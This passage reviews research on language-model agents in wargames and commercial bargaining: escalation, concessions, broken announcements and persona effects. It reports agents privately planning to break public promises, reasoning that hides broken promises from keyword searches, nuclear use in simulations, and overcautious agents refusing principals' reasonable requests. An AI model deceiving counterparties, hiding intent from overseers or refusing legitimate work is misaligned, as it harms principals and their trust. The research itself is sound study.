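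A separate experiment supports this. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models on four versions of a conflict game, with 80 games of each version. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. That fell to 42.5 percent when the agents could exchange messages, and rose to 100 percent when they were told that the game would last exactly ten periods. Because the deadline was a separate treatment, its effect is much easier to isolate than in Payne's study. The most belligerent model was GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.2, which looked so passive in Payne's open-ended games. This is another reason not to treat restraint as a fixed trait of a company's models.

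Deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but it never conceded, with or without one. An agent that seems mild in a trial with no time limit may therefore behave differently when its principal faces a real deadline, such as the end of the financial year.

### Replies to Payne

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, blame the texts that models learn from. They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The missile trade of 1962 fits this explanation well, since for decades people could read about Kennedy's firmness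 but not his concession.

Panda and Reddie also argue that a game between language models is not really a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They see Payne's results as evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. That limits what strategists can learn from the study, but it isn't a reason to avoid using the study to learn about AI agents.

Dustin League and William Dawson suspect that escalation by AI players comes from the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. After the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and staged no demonstrations.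 In the third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This is suggestive because changing one side's objective had more effect than changing its arsenal. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the missing goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They also report that the players found "off-ramps", which could mean that one side gave ground or just that both sides stopped short of war.

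Other work also finds that framing matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. When the scenario was framed around coercion, the overall share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent, and it rose for every model. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated wars in which the model had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. The most common results were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining after severe damage. Decisive victories were rare, whereas Payne's rules always produced a winner. Keay's simulations still included nuclear use, usually when one side was about to lose a conventional war.

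Presenting a decision as a game can change what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's moves in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give an official.

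Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, as he expected, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of his tournament with them. The closest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a set of single questions on nuclear policy. The company Scale AI developed it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as a way to compare how current models respond before governments rely on them. In its questions about escalation, a model can threaten force, use force or choose "No Escalation". None of these options is a concession, so the benchmark can show whether newer models are less aggressive but not whether they would give ground.

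### Making an agent less aggressive

Two years before Payne's study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that a 2025 study found similar results with 12 later models.

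GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive model and the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. This fits Payne's guess that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused part of this wargame to test whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard test. They first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then returned to the highest temperature and added short passages to the prompt. One summarized research on escalation. Another asked the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking its adversaries.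 A third asked it to list strategies for de-escalation.

| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation before each move cut its escalation score by more than half, while telling it about escalation had very little effect. Without any changes, the model took a nuclear action about 0.08 times per country in each simulation, or roughly six times in ten runs. It took none with the de-escalation prompt. These are large effects for fewer than 50 extra words, but they come from one small model and ten runs of each version. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every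 version.

The score mainly measures aggression. Peace talks and disarmament count as −2 and a nuclear attack counts as 60, so it takes 30 peaceful moves to cancel out one nuclear strike. The simulations also began with no dispute under way, so at the start no country had a demand to give up or a threat to withdraw. Elbaum and Panter found that their changes led to more de-escalatory actions, but they acknowledge that the wargame does not measure how well each country achieved its own goals, which a principal would want to know. Li and Shi's example of the car seller's agent suggests that it is easy to build an agent that keeps the peace by accepting bad terms.

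### Mandates written as characters

Human negotiators have a related weakness called escalation of commitment, in which they persist with a failing choice because of what they have already put into it. People are especially prone to this when they made the original choice themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used 6,500 trials across four studies to test whether OpenAI's o4-mini does the same.

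In the first study, the model played a financial executive. It put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between them. On average, it gave the division it had first chosen $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the failed choice, the model gave the division $5.18 million, slightly more than when the choice was its own. People usually do the opposite and give more to their own failed choices. In the second study, the model advised another executive. When he wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model supported him in none of 500 trials.

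The third study had quite different results. After a first investment had gone badly, two copies of the model discussed the second over three rounds of messages. They escalated their commitment in 46.2 percent of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2 percent when they were equals. Barkett and colleagues elsewhere describe the model as rational in all of the first three studies, which can't be right if these figures are. The figures need some caution, though, because the averages reported for the two groups don't fit the one reported for both together. If the finding holds up, a principal can't count on a second agent to talk the first out of a bad position.

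In the fourth study, the prompt cast the model as a vice-president who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was now declining while its rival gained momentum. His stock options depended on the failing division, his reputation and job were at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the failing division 69 percent on average, and at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of trials.

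Barkett and colleagues interpret this as a bias that appears when a model's assigned identity becomes tied to a decision. A simpler explanation for at least part of it may be that the model was accurately playing a self-interested character, since someone whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to send it money. The study also added all the pressures at once, with no version that had the long career but not the stock options or the divorce, so it can't show which detail mattered. And the task had no opponent, so the model was deciding whether to keep or abandon an investment, not whether to concede or withdraw a threat.

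Whichever explanation is right, the result gives principals reason to be careful about the personas they write into mandates. Many people instruct a language model by telling it who it is. A firm might write, "You are a veteran buyer, famous for never going back on a final offer." This gives the agent a reputation to protect, even if neither the agent nor the firm has one. Payne's simulated leaders had similar biographies, full of worries about prestige and weakness.

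Suppose the buyer of the machine has told his colleagues that 75 is his final offer, and that the embarrassment of going back on this would be as bad for him as losing 5. The machine is worth 100 to him, so paying 80 would still leave him 15 better off than no deal. An agent given those figures can work this out and accept. An agent told only to be a famous hard-liner can't make the calculation, and may turn the deal down to protect its persona's fictional career.

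Nobody seems to have tested this directly in bargaining. The effect may be small when the instruction is only about style, as it was in Project Deal, but the risk is probably greater when the character has something to lose. Such a character brings little advantage in return, because the other side normally can't read the mandate.

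## Whether announcements by language-model agents can be relied on

When an AI agent announces one thing and does another, its principal bears any loss and may not know what the agent said. If language models behave as though their words have no consequences, a counterparty should treat their announcements as cheap talk. The gaps between signal and action in Payne's wargame suggest that models might behave this way, but his models acted before their opponents had seen the signal. In other experiments, agents see each other's announcements before deciding whether to follow through on their own.

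### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had five agents play ten rounds of a simple game together. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan of what it will do and what it will announce. The agents then make public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent chooses an action and then learns what the others did. Breaking an announcement carries no penalty, and each agent is prompted to maximize its own outcome.

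In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap dish is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 more. A diner does best by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, provided the others order the cheap dish.

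The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fish a lake that collapses if the group takes too much | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer for a task that someone has to do | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
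| Pay into a pool that grows and is shared equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Work on a project that pays according to the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Across all 18 combinations, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements. In 79 percent of those cases, the agent had privately planned a different action before making the announcement. That share was over 90 percent in the most deceptive conditions.

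Writing the plans may have caused some of the deception they recorded. In the planning prompt, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which hints that the two could differ. The agent then saw its plan again when it chose its action. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

An agent can break an announcement without having meant to deceive. If it says it will go to the bar and then hears three others say the same, it has a good reason to stay at home. Broken announcements also don't necessarily harm anyone, even when they are frequent. In the restaurant game, the five Llama agents announced that they would order expensive food but nearly always ordered cheap food, so they earned almost the maximum the group could share.

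Some models became more truthful over repeated rounds. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 percent in the second. Its earnings did not improve, because it was now truthfully announcing that it would order the expensive dish. In the game with the shared pool, the share of announcements Claude broke fell from 100 to 8 percent over ten rounds, while its average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50. GPT-5.2 became just as truthful in that game but ended up earning about what it would have earned if nobody had paid in.

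After each round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and each agent saw the ratings it had given but not those it had received. A broken announcement could therefore hurt an agent only by changing how the others played, which is a loss of trust with counterparties rather than an audience cost of the kind Fearon described.

### When only one side believes announcements

Llama did worse in mixed groups. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 and they earned $2.37 each. When the others announced that they would order cheaply, Llama tended to order cheaply, but the others then ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treated the announcements as binding, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk.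 Llama's losses increased when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

The pattern is less uniform than the paper's main text suggests. Its appendix reports that two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. The gaps were also much smaller in most of the other games. Still, a principal can't assume that agents from two companies are equally likely to do what they announce. Llama often broke its own announcements too, so an agent's willingness to mislead others doesn't indicate that it will be sceptical of them.

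### Promises that the researchers wrote

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same six games but played each only once and assigned the model its announcement. They told the model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. They tested every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three to five players.

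Nine models departed from the assigned announcement 56.6 percent of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models broke their word 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense.

The researchers assigned the announcements, so every model faced the same temptations and the comparison between models is fair. But no sensible player would make or keep many of these announcements. In the project game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the prompt assigns the model an announced effort of 5 and everyone else an announced effort of 2, keeping its word would earn the model 6 − 10 = −4. Cutting its effort to 2 would earn it 6 − 4 = 2 without lowering the others' earnings. The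 56.6 percent includes many cases like this, so a principal can't use it to estimate how often an agent would break a promise it had chosen to make.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that abandon assigned announcements would probably abandon their own as well. This is plausible, but people often feel less bound by statements that someone else chose for them. The study also has no condition without an announcement, so a model that passed up a selfish gain may have been honoring its announcement or may just have been considerate.

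The researchers also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that the agent was breaking its announcement, so a principal who searches an agent's reasoning for words like "lie" or "betray" may miss most of its broken promises. This finding is consistent with the deliberate plans in *When Agents Lie*, where the prompt explicitly asked each agent to plan its announcement.

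### Fewer wars before anyone has read a message

If announcements are so unreliable, it is surprising that public messages cut wars from 65 to 42.5 percent of games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each game, two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The paper's figures imply the following rates for each model, based on 20 games per cell:

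| Model | War without messages | War with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

The paper attributes the reduction in wars to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the wars makes this doubtful. Each agent wrote its message at the same time as it chose its action, and the other agent could read the message only in the next period. In the first period, 51 of the 52 wars began without messages, and 33 of the 34 began with them. The whole reduction of 18 wars therefore happened before either agent had read a message from the other. When no war began in the first period, peace almost always lasted, whether or not the agents could send messages.

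So the reduction can't have come from agents believing each other's promises. Perhaps the models treated the game as a relationship worth preserving because the other side would read their messages. In some games, GPT-5 tried to make peace safer by proposing that each side announce any attack one period ahead, but nothing bound either agent to that rule.

The messages mainly reduced the number of wars in which both sides attacked at once, from 27 to 7. Wars in which one agent attacked while the other held back barely changed in number, going from 25 to 27. Because many more agents held back when they could talk, the risk that an agent holding back would be attacked fell from about 31 to 23 percent, which is still high for a principal whose agent offers peace first.

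### Steadier behaviour is not the same as honesty

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. They tested four small open models on four two-player games, ranging from strong conflict to shared interests. Each game had six framings, such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 ten-round matches, each agent sent a one-sentence message that the other read before acting.

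Agents switched actions in 63.8 percent of possible cases without messages and 18.9 percent with them. The effect was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. In five combinations, all framed as social or team interactions, messages made agents switch more. Agents that could talk also settled on mutually beneficial outcomes more often and earned more.

The average depends heavily on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Without messages, they switched in over 90 percent of cases, typically alternating between the two actions for the whole match. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Larger models may not alternate like this even without messages.

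Lorè and colleagues also replayed past decisions with different text in place of the partner's message. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 4.8 points and the real message reduced it by 4.4. For Qwen, irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points and the real message by 12.9. Some of the immediate effect therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, regardless of its content.

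These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The Llama diners who announced one dish and ordered another would count as extremely stable by Lorè and colleagues' measure, since they did the same thing in nearly every round. Messages can make agents calmer or more consistent without helping anyone predict what a particular agent will do next. A supplier facing an agent like these diners might predict its behaviour quite well from its past actions but learn nothing from its promises.

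None of these experiments is about threats. Agents usually break a promise to cooperate because they gain by it, while they usually drop a threat to avoid a loss. The high rates of broken announcements make it likely that a model would also drop a threat when carrying it out was no longer worthwhile, but they don't prove it.

### Public messages, private messages and an audience

Under Fearon's theory, public statements should bind more than private ones. The closest comparison is in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), where five agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Averaged over six models, agents contributed something 59 percent of the time without communication, 70 percent with private messages and 92 percent with public ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages (31.5 percent) than with none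 (55.5 percent).

This may support Fearon, but a public message also makes coordination easier by reaching four partners at once. Everyone who read the messages was also a player, so nobody was in the position of the buyer's colleagues, who have no part in the bargain but can punish him for backing down.

Other experiments vary who is watching but don't test commitments. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), agents debated decisions such as a promotion, and gave both a public and a confidential statement at every turn. The two statements normally took different sides in about 3 percent of turns. This rose to 40 percent when the prompt gave an agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, for example because it owed the other side a favour. The rate was about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

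In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tell some agents that future opponents will see their choice and others that it is anonymous, but the agents make no promise beforehand. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) does involve bargaining, and an agent's private notes and public messages expressed the same attitude in only 44.5 percent of turns. But the numbers it demanded were often the same in both, so a tougher tone in public did not necessarily mean a tougher demand.

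None of these experiments has an agent make a threat in front of an outside audience that can punish it for backing down, so it is still unknown whether a language model can be made to act as if it had an audience cost of its own. The debates suggest that a few sentences about social pressure can change what a model says in public. But that pressure was to agree with someone, and a model that gives way so easily might drop a threat as soon as its audience preferred peace.

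Even if such a prompt worked, the cost would exist only in the text, and whoever controls the text could delete it. Many agents also stop running when their task ends. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent can't keep because it will no longer be running when they come due. If an agent shuts down on Friday and its promise is broken on Monday, its principal can suffer for it but the agent can't.

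### Making the principal's loss count

Suppose the buyer's agent asks the seller to hold the machine until Friday and promises to pay 80 for it. On Thursday, a dealer offers an identical machine for 70. An agent told to get the best price will break its promise and save 10. But the buyer will need spare parts from the first seller, and losing her trust will cost him 15, so he will end up 5 worse off.

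He can avoid this by writing the loss of 15 into the mandate, as with the embarrassment of going back on a final offer. If he instead forbids the agent to break promises, it will pay 80 even when the dealer is asking 50, although he would gladly lose 15 to save 30.

There is some evidence that written instructions help agents keep promises. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models act as office assistants. The assistant promises one employee that it will do something, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and someone else later tells it not to. With no policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs when a colleague directly told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 percent, mostly without asking the person they had promised.

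A one-paragraph policy fixed much of this by allowing only the person who made the request, or someone they named, to cancel it. The share of cases the assistant handled entirely correctly rose from 35 to 63 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50 to 81 percent for gpt-6.1-sol. The policy did not stop smaller models from making a different mistake, carrying out promises after the right person had cancelled them.

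Without the policy, models also failed to keep promises that nobody had cancelled, in 8 to 64 percent of runs. Some of these failures came from one badly specified task, but forgetting seems to be a real problem. Having the agent keep a list of its promises as well as follow the policy raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 percent. The experiment shows that instructions can reduce forgetfulness and misplaced obedience. It doesn't show that an agent would turn down the dealer's 70, because the assistants had no incentive to break their word.

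The evidence that outside punishment keeps agents honest is weaker than it looks. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 percent once a manager could take tokens from players. But only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test with no manager, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent, so punishment may explain little of the first increase. Qwen Plus kept making false promises even with a manager.

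A charge in the mandate also doesn't reassure the seller, because she can't see it when she decides whether to turn other buyers away until Friday. She would have better reason to wait if the buyer had kept his word in earlier dealings with her, or if he had signed a contract she could enforce.

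## How language-model agents concede in commercial bargaining

Firms already use agents to haggle over prices, and most of that haggling involves no threats and few promises. The two sides exchange offers until they agree or give up. A buyer's agent that offers 65 for a machine, then 72, then 76 has made two concessions. If it called 72 its final offer, it also backed down by offering 76. Most researchers who study commercial bargaining score agents on the terms they reach, so they would treat the two concessions alike.

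### What counts as a concession

Price negotiations differ in where each side opens, how far and when it moves, and where the talks end. Suppose two buying agents, in separate negotiations, each open at 60 for a machine and end up paying 80. One raises its offer by 5 four times, while the other repeats 60 three times and then jumps to 80. Both concede 20, but the seller has more reason to walk away from the second agent before it raises its offer.

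The impasse rate, the share of talks that end without a deal, matters as much as the price. If a buyer values the machine at 100, an agent that pays 70 but reaches a deal only half the time gains him 15 on average, while an agent that always reaches a deal at 80 gains him 20.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, try to capture the timing of concessions in one number. They fit a curve to each side's offers:

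offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe an agent that holds out, moves quickly and then holds out again. The price at the middle of the curve is *d*, and *b* is half the total movement. A larger *a* makes the movement more sudden, and *c* shifts it earlier or later. The Concession-Rigidity Index then depends on *a* and the number of turns, *T*:

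index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

The fast part of the curve lasts 1.32/|*a*| turns. In a six-turn negotiation, an agent that makes most of its concessions within a turn and a half scores 0.75, while one that spreads them over all six turns scores 0.

The index is easy to misread because *b* does not appear in it. It measures how abruptly an agent concedes and gives little information about how much. An agent that raises its offer by only 1 every turn scores close to 0, while one that holds out for a few turns and then concedes everything at once scores close to 1. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns on which an agent refuses to move, which is a different quantity with much the same problem.

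### Rigid sellers who sold at their floor

Shah and colleagues used the sale of a house. The seller was asking $240,000 but would accept $225,000, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house. For each of four small OpenAI models, the researchers ran 100 negotiations in which the model played both sides. These are the results when the two sides could talk:

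| | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

The models in Shah and colleagues' study gave in too easily as sellers, not as buyers. GPT-4o-mini's seller typically sold at its floor price, even though it had the highest score in the table, which made it look more rigid than a human. Shah and colleagues take GPT-4.1-mini's very low score as a buyer to suggest over-compliance, but that buyer typically paid $225,000, the best price any buyer could get.

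The offers help explain the prices. All four models' buyers made offers centred on $225,000, compared with about $230,000 for human buyers, and the sellers came down most or all of the way to meet them. These results may owe more to the instructions than to skill at buying. In the buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print, which come from a second experiment, the buyer's target price is $225,000, the same as the seller's floor.

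The second experiment varied which side had the stronger position. For example, one seller faced heavy demand and could wait, while another had to sell during a recession. When the prompts included details of the house and recent local sales, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano at a median of $233,800 or more. o4-mini reacted in the wrong direction, with a median price of $235,000 when the buyer had the stronger position and $226,300 when the seller did.

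An agent that ignores its principal's position will make unnecessary concessions and hold out when doing so is too risky. Shah and colleagues contrast this with the way humans adapt, but they report no human results for the six versions. They also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, which is a broad conclusion to draw from four small models whose capabilities were already modest when the study appeared.

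### What the model, the vendor and the prompt each change

Liang and Xu tested a wider range of models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These included older, cheaper models and flagships such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely.

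The prompt also tells each agent how much delay reduces both sides' gains. At a patience of 0.9, a gain of 100 is worth 81 if the parties agree in the third round. Game theory predicts that players who reason perfectly under these rules will settle after 1.25 rounds on average, because a buyer who goes first makes an acceptable offer at once and a seller who goes first needs at most one counteroffer.

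In the 2,160 baseline negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Of these, 98.9 percent ended in agreement, after an average of 2.98 rounds. The table compares the effects of four choices a firm might make. "Gain achieved" is the share of the largest possible joint gain that the two sides obtained, ignoring the cost of delay.

| Choice | Rounds | Gain achieved | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
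| Oldest models → flagships | 2.75 → 3.25 | 91.0% → 98.9% | 46% → 61% |
| Flagship from OpenAI / Google / Alibaba | 2.68 / 3.31 / 3.75 | 98.2% / 99.8% / 98.7% | 38% / 54% / 91% |
| Prompt describes an impatient buyer → an impatient seller | 2.63 → 2.82 | 95.0% → 95.5% | 40% → 71% |
| Messages allowed → offers only | 2.98 → 3.15 | 95.4% → 92.8% | little change overall |

Better models found better contracts but took longer to agree on them. Some of that extra time was hard bargaining. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks averaged 2.46 rounds and the seller kept about 65 percent of the gain. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, they averaged 2.03 rounds and the seller kept 48 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the rise in the buyer's share between the oldest models and the flagships.

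Qwen's 91 percent as a buyer came against a copy of itself, so it reflects weak selling as well as strong buying. When the three flagships bargained with one another, Qwen kept 27 percent of the gain as a seller. Gemini split the gain almost evenly with its own copy, but against the other two it took 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. A firm that tests its agent only against a copy of that agent could badly misjudge how it will perform against other firms' agents.

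All nine models also divided the gain more evenly than theory predicts. The impatient buyer's predicted share was about 13 percent and the patient buyer's about 91 percent, but the agents got 40 and 71 percent. This helps a principal in a weak bargaining position, but it is a problem for one who expects an agent to take full advantage of a strong position.

Telling an agent to be patient does not always help. Liang and Xu calculated what a firm would earn if its real patience was 0.9 and it could put 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 in the prompt. With the agent as seller, the firm earned the most on average by giving the true value, for all nine models. With the agent as buyer, the firm did better by giving a lower value for five of the nine. One possible reason is that these models bargain too hard when told to be patient, and lose more to delay than they gain on the terms.

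A round between two agents takes seconds, so a few extra rounds may cost firms almost nothing. Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test rather than an estimate of what firms lose. They deliberately gave neither side an alternative to a deal, so neither could credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere. Any profitable contract was better than none, so it is not surprising that nearly all the talks ended in agreement.

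### A ruthless agent and the agents that left

Agents had more reason to leave in a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which met in a round-robin tournament. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Liang and Xu report a total of 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations.

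The organizers measured warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and dominance, meaning how forcefully an agent pursued its own interests. Warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents could get better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations were more likely to end in an impasse. An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal".

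An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics because "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to win much. For example, a ruthless agent that gets 30 of the 40 available in each completed sale of the machine but closes only four sales in ten would average 12 per attempt, less than the 18 averaged by an agent that settles for 20 and closes nine in ten.

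When an agent walks away from a bully, that is evidence that language models don't always give way to whoever pushes hardest. The agent gives up a possible gain, much as an insulted person might. It may also just be following its prompt, if the bully never offers enough.

Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table even if the other side treats it badly. So a large retailer's agent might get away with bullying a supplier that has no other customer, but would probably do worse with suppliers that have many other buyers.

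Warmth may not have caused the better results in the competition, because participants chose their own prompts and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers vary an agent's warmth and dominance separately, in small steps, and hold each setting steady across many negotiations. That is hard to do with people, who tend to act as if they must choose between the two. The test would also show whether an agent can be pleasant and still refuse a price just as firmly, which would be useful to anyone who wants to leave the other side room to retreat.

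### Giving in under pressure

An agent can respond to an ultimatum by walking away or by giving in, which Li and Shi call capitulation. An agent capitulates if it gives up its principal's stated position because of an ultimatum, false urgency or simple repetition, even if it reveals nothing confidential.

Capitulation can be hard to distinguish from a sensible concession, even in Li and Shi's example of the used car with a $12,000 minimum. The seller's briefing also says she will walk away below $11,500. When the buyer threatened to leave, her agent gave in at exactly $11,500, which was below her minimum but not below her walk-away price. If the buyer would really have left and the seller preferred $11,500 to no sale, the agent got her a deal she wanted. Its mistake was to concede immediately, without making a counteroffer or asking her which figure to use.

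Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 core scenarios, each with three versions of the instructions, and used other language models to judge whether the agent had harmed its principal. The judges found harm in less than 20 percent of runs for nine models, in more than half for three, and in between for one. These figures combine capitulation with five other kinds of failure, so they do not show how often agents give in under pressure.

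The three worst models mostly failed in the opposite way, by being so defensive that they refused reasonable requests from their own principals, such as summarizing the principal's notes. GPT-5 failed 93 percent of the time in a set of 24 new scenarios. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty did not solve this problem, and the methods Li and Shi tried generally reduced leaks but increased refusals.

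This trade-off could affect how easily a principal can back down, although the benchmark does not test that. A principal who has told her agent to hold firm may later tell it to accept less. An agent trained to resist pressure has to recognize that this instruction comes from her and not from the counterparty. If it can't, she will find it hard to back down through the agent.

### How much of the principal gets into the agent

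Liang and Xu wrote the prompts themselves, so their results don't reflect differences between principals. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra studied those differences in *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same market.

Agents built on the same software negotiated prices that were, if anything, more spread out than those negotiated between people. When each agent faced a range of counterparties, its results varied with the identity and personality of the person who wrote its instructions, even though the agent had no information about that person's characteristics. That person often affected the results more than the information or code the agents shared.

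A stubborn person can produce a stubborn agent without meaning to. Delegation may spare her the argument with the supplier, but her temperament still affects how she words the mandate. The supplier may also be able to learn something about her from how her agent bargains.

Some people are better than others at getting an agent to do what they want. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), which reproduces part of the paper's abstract, reports that Imas and his co-authors call this skill "machine fluency" and found that it varied with the type of person. A buyer who writes "don't go above 75" may mean that he hopes to pay 75 or that he would rather lose the deal than pay more. A colleague would probably ask which he meant. An agent that takes him literally will turn down 80, and nobody else will know that the refusal came from a badly worded instruction.

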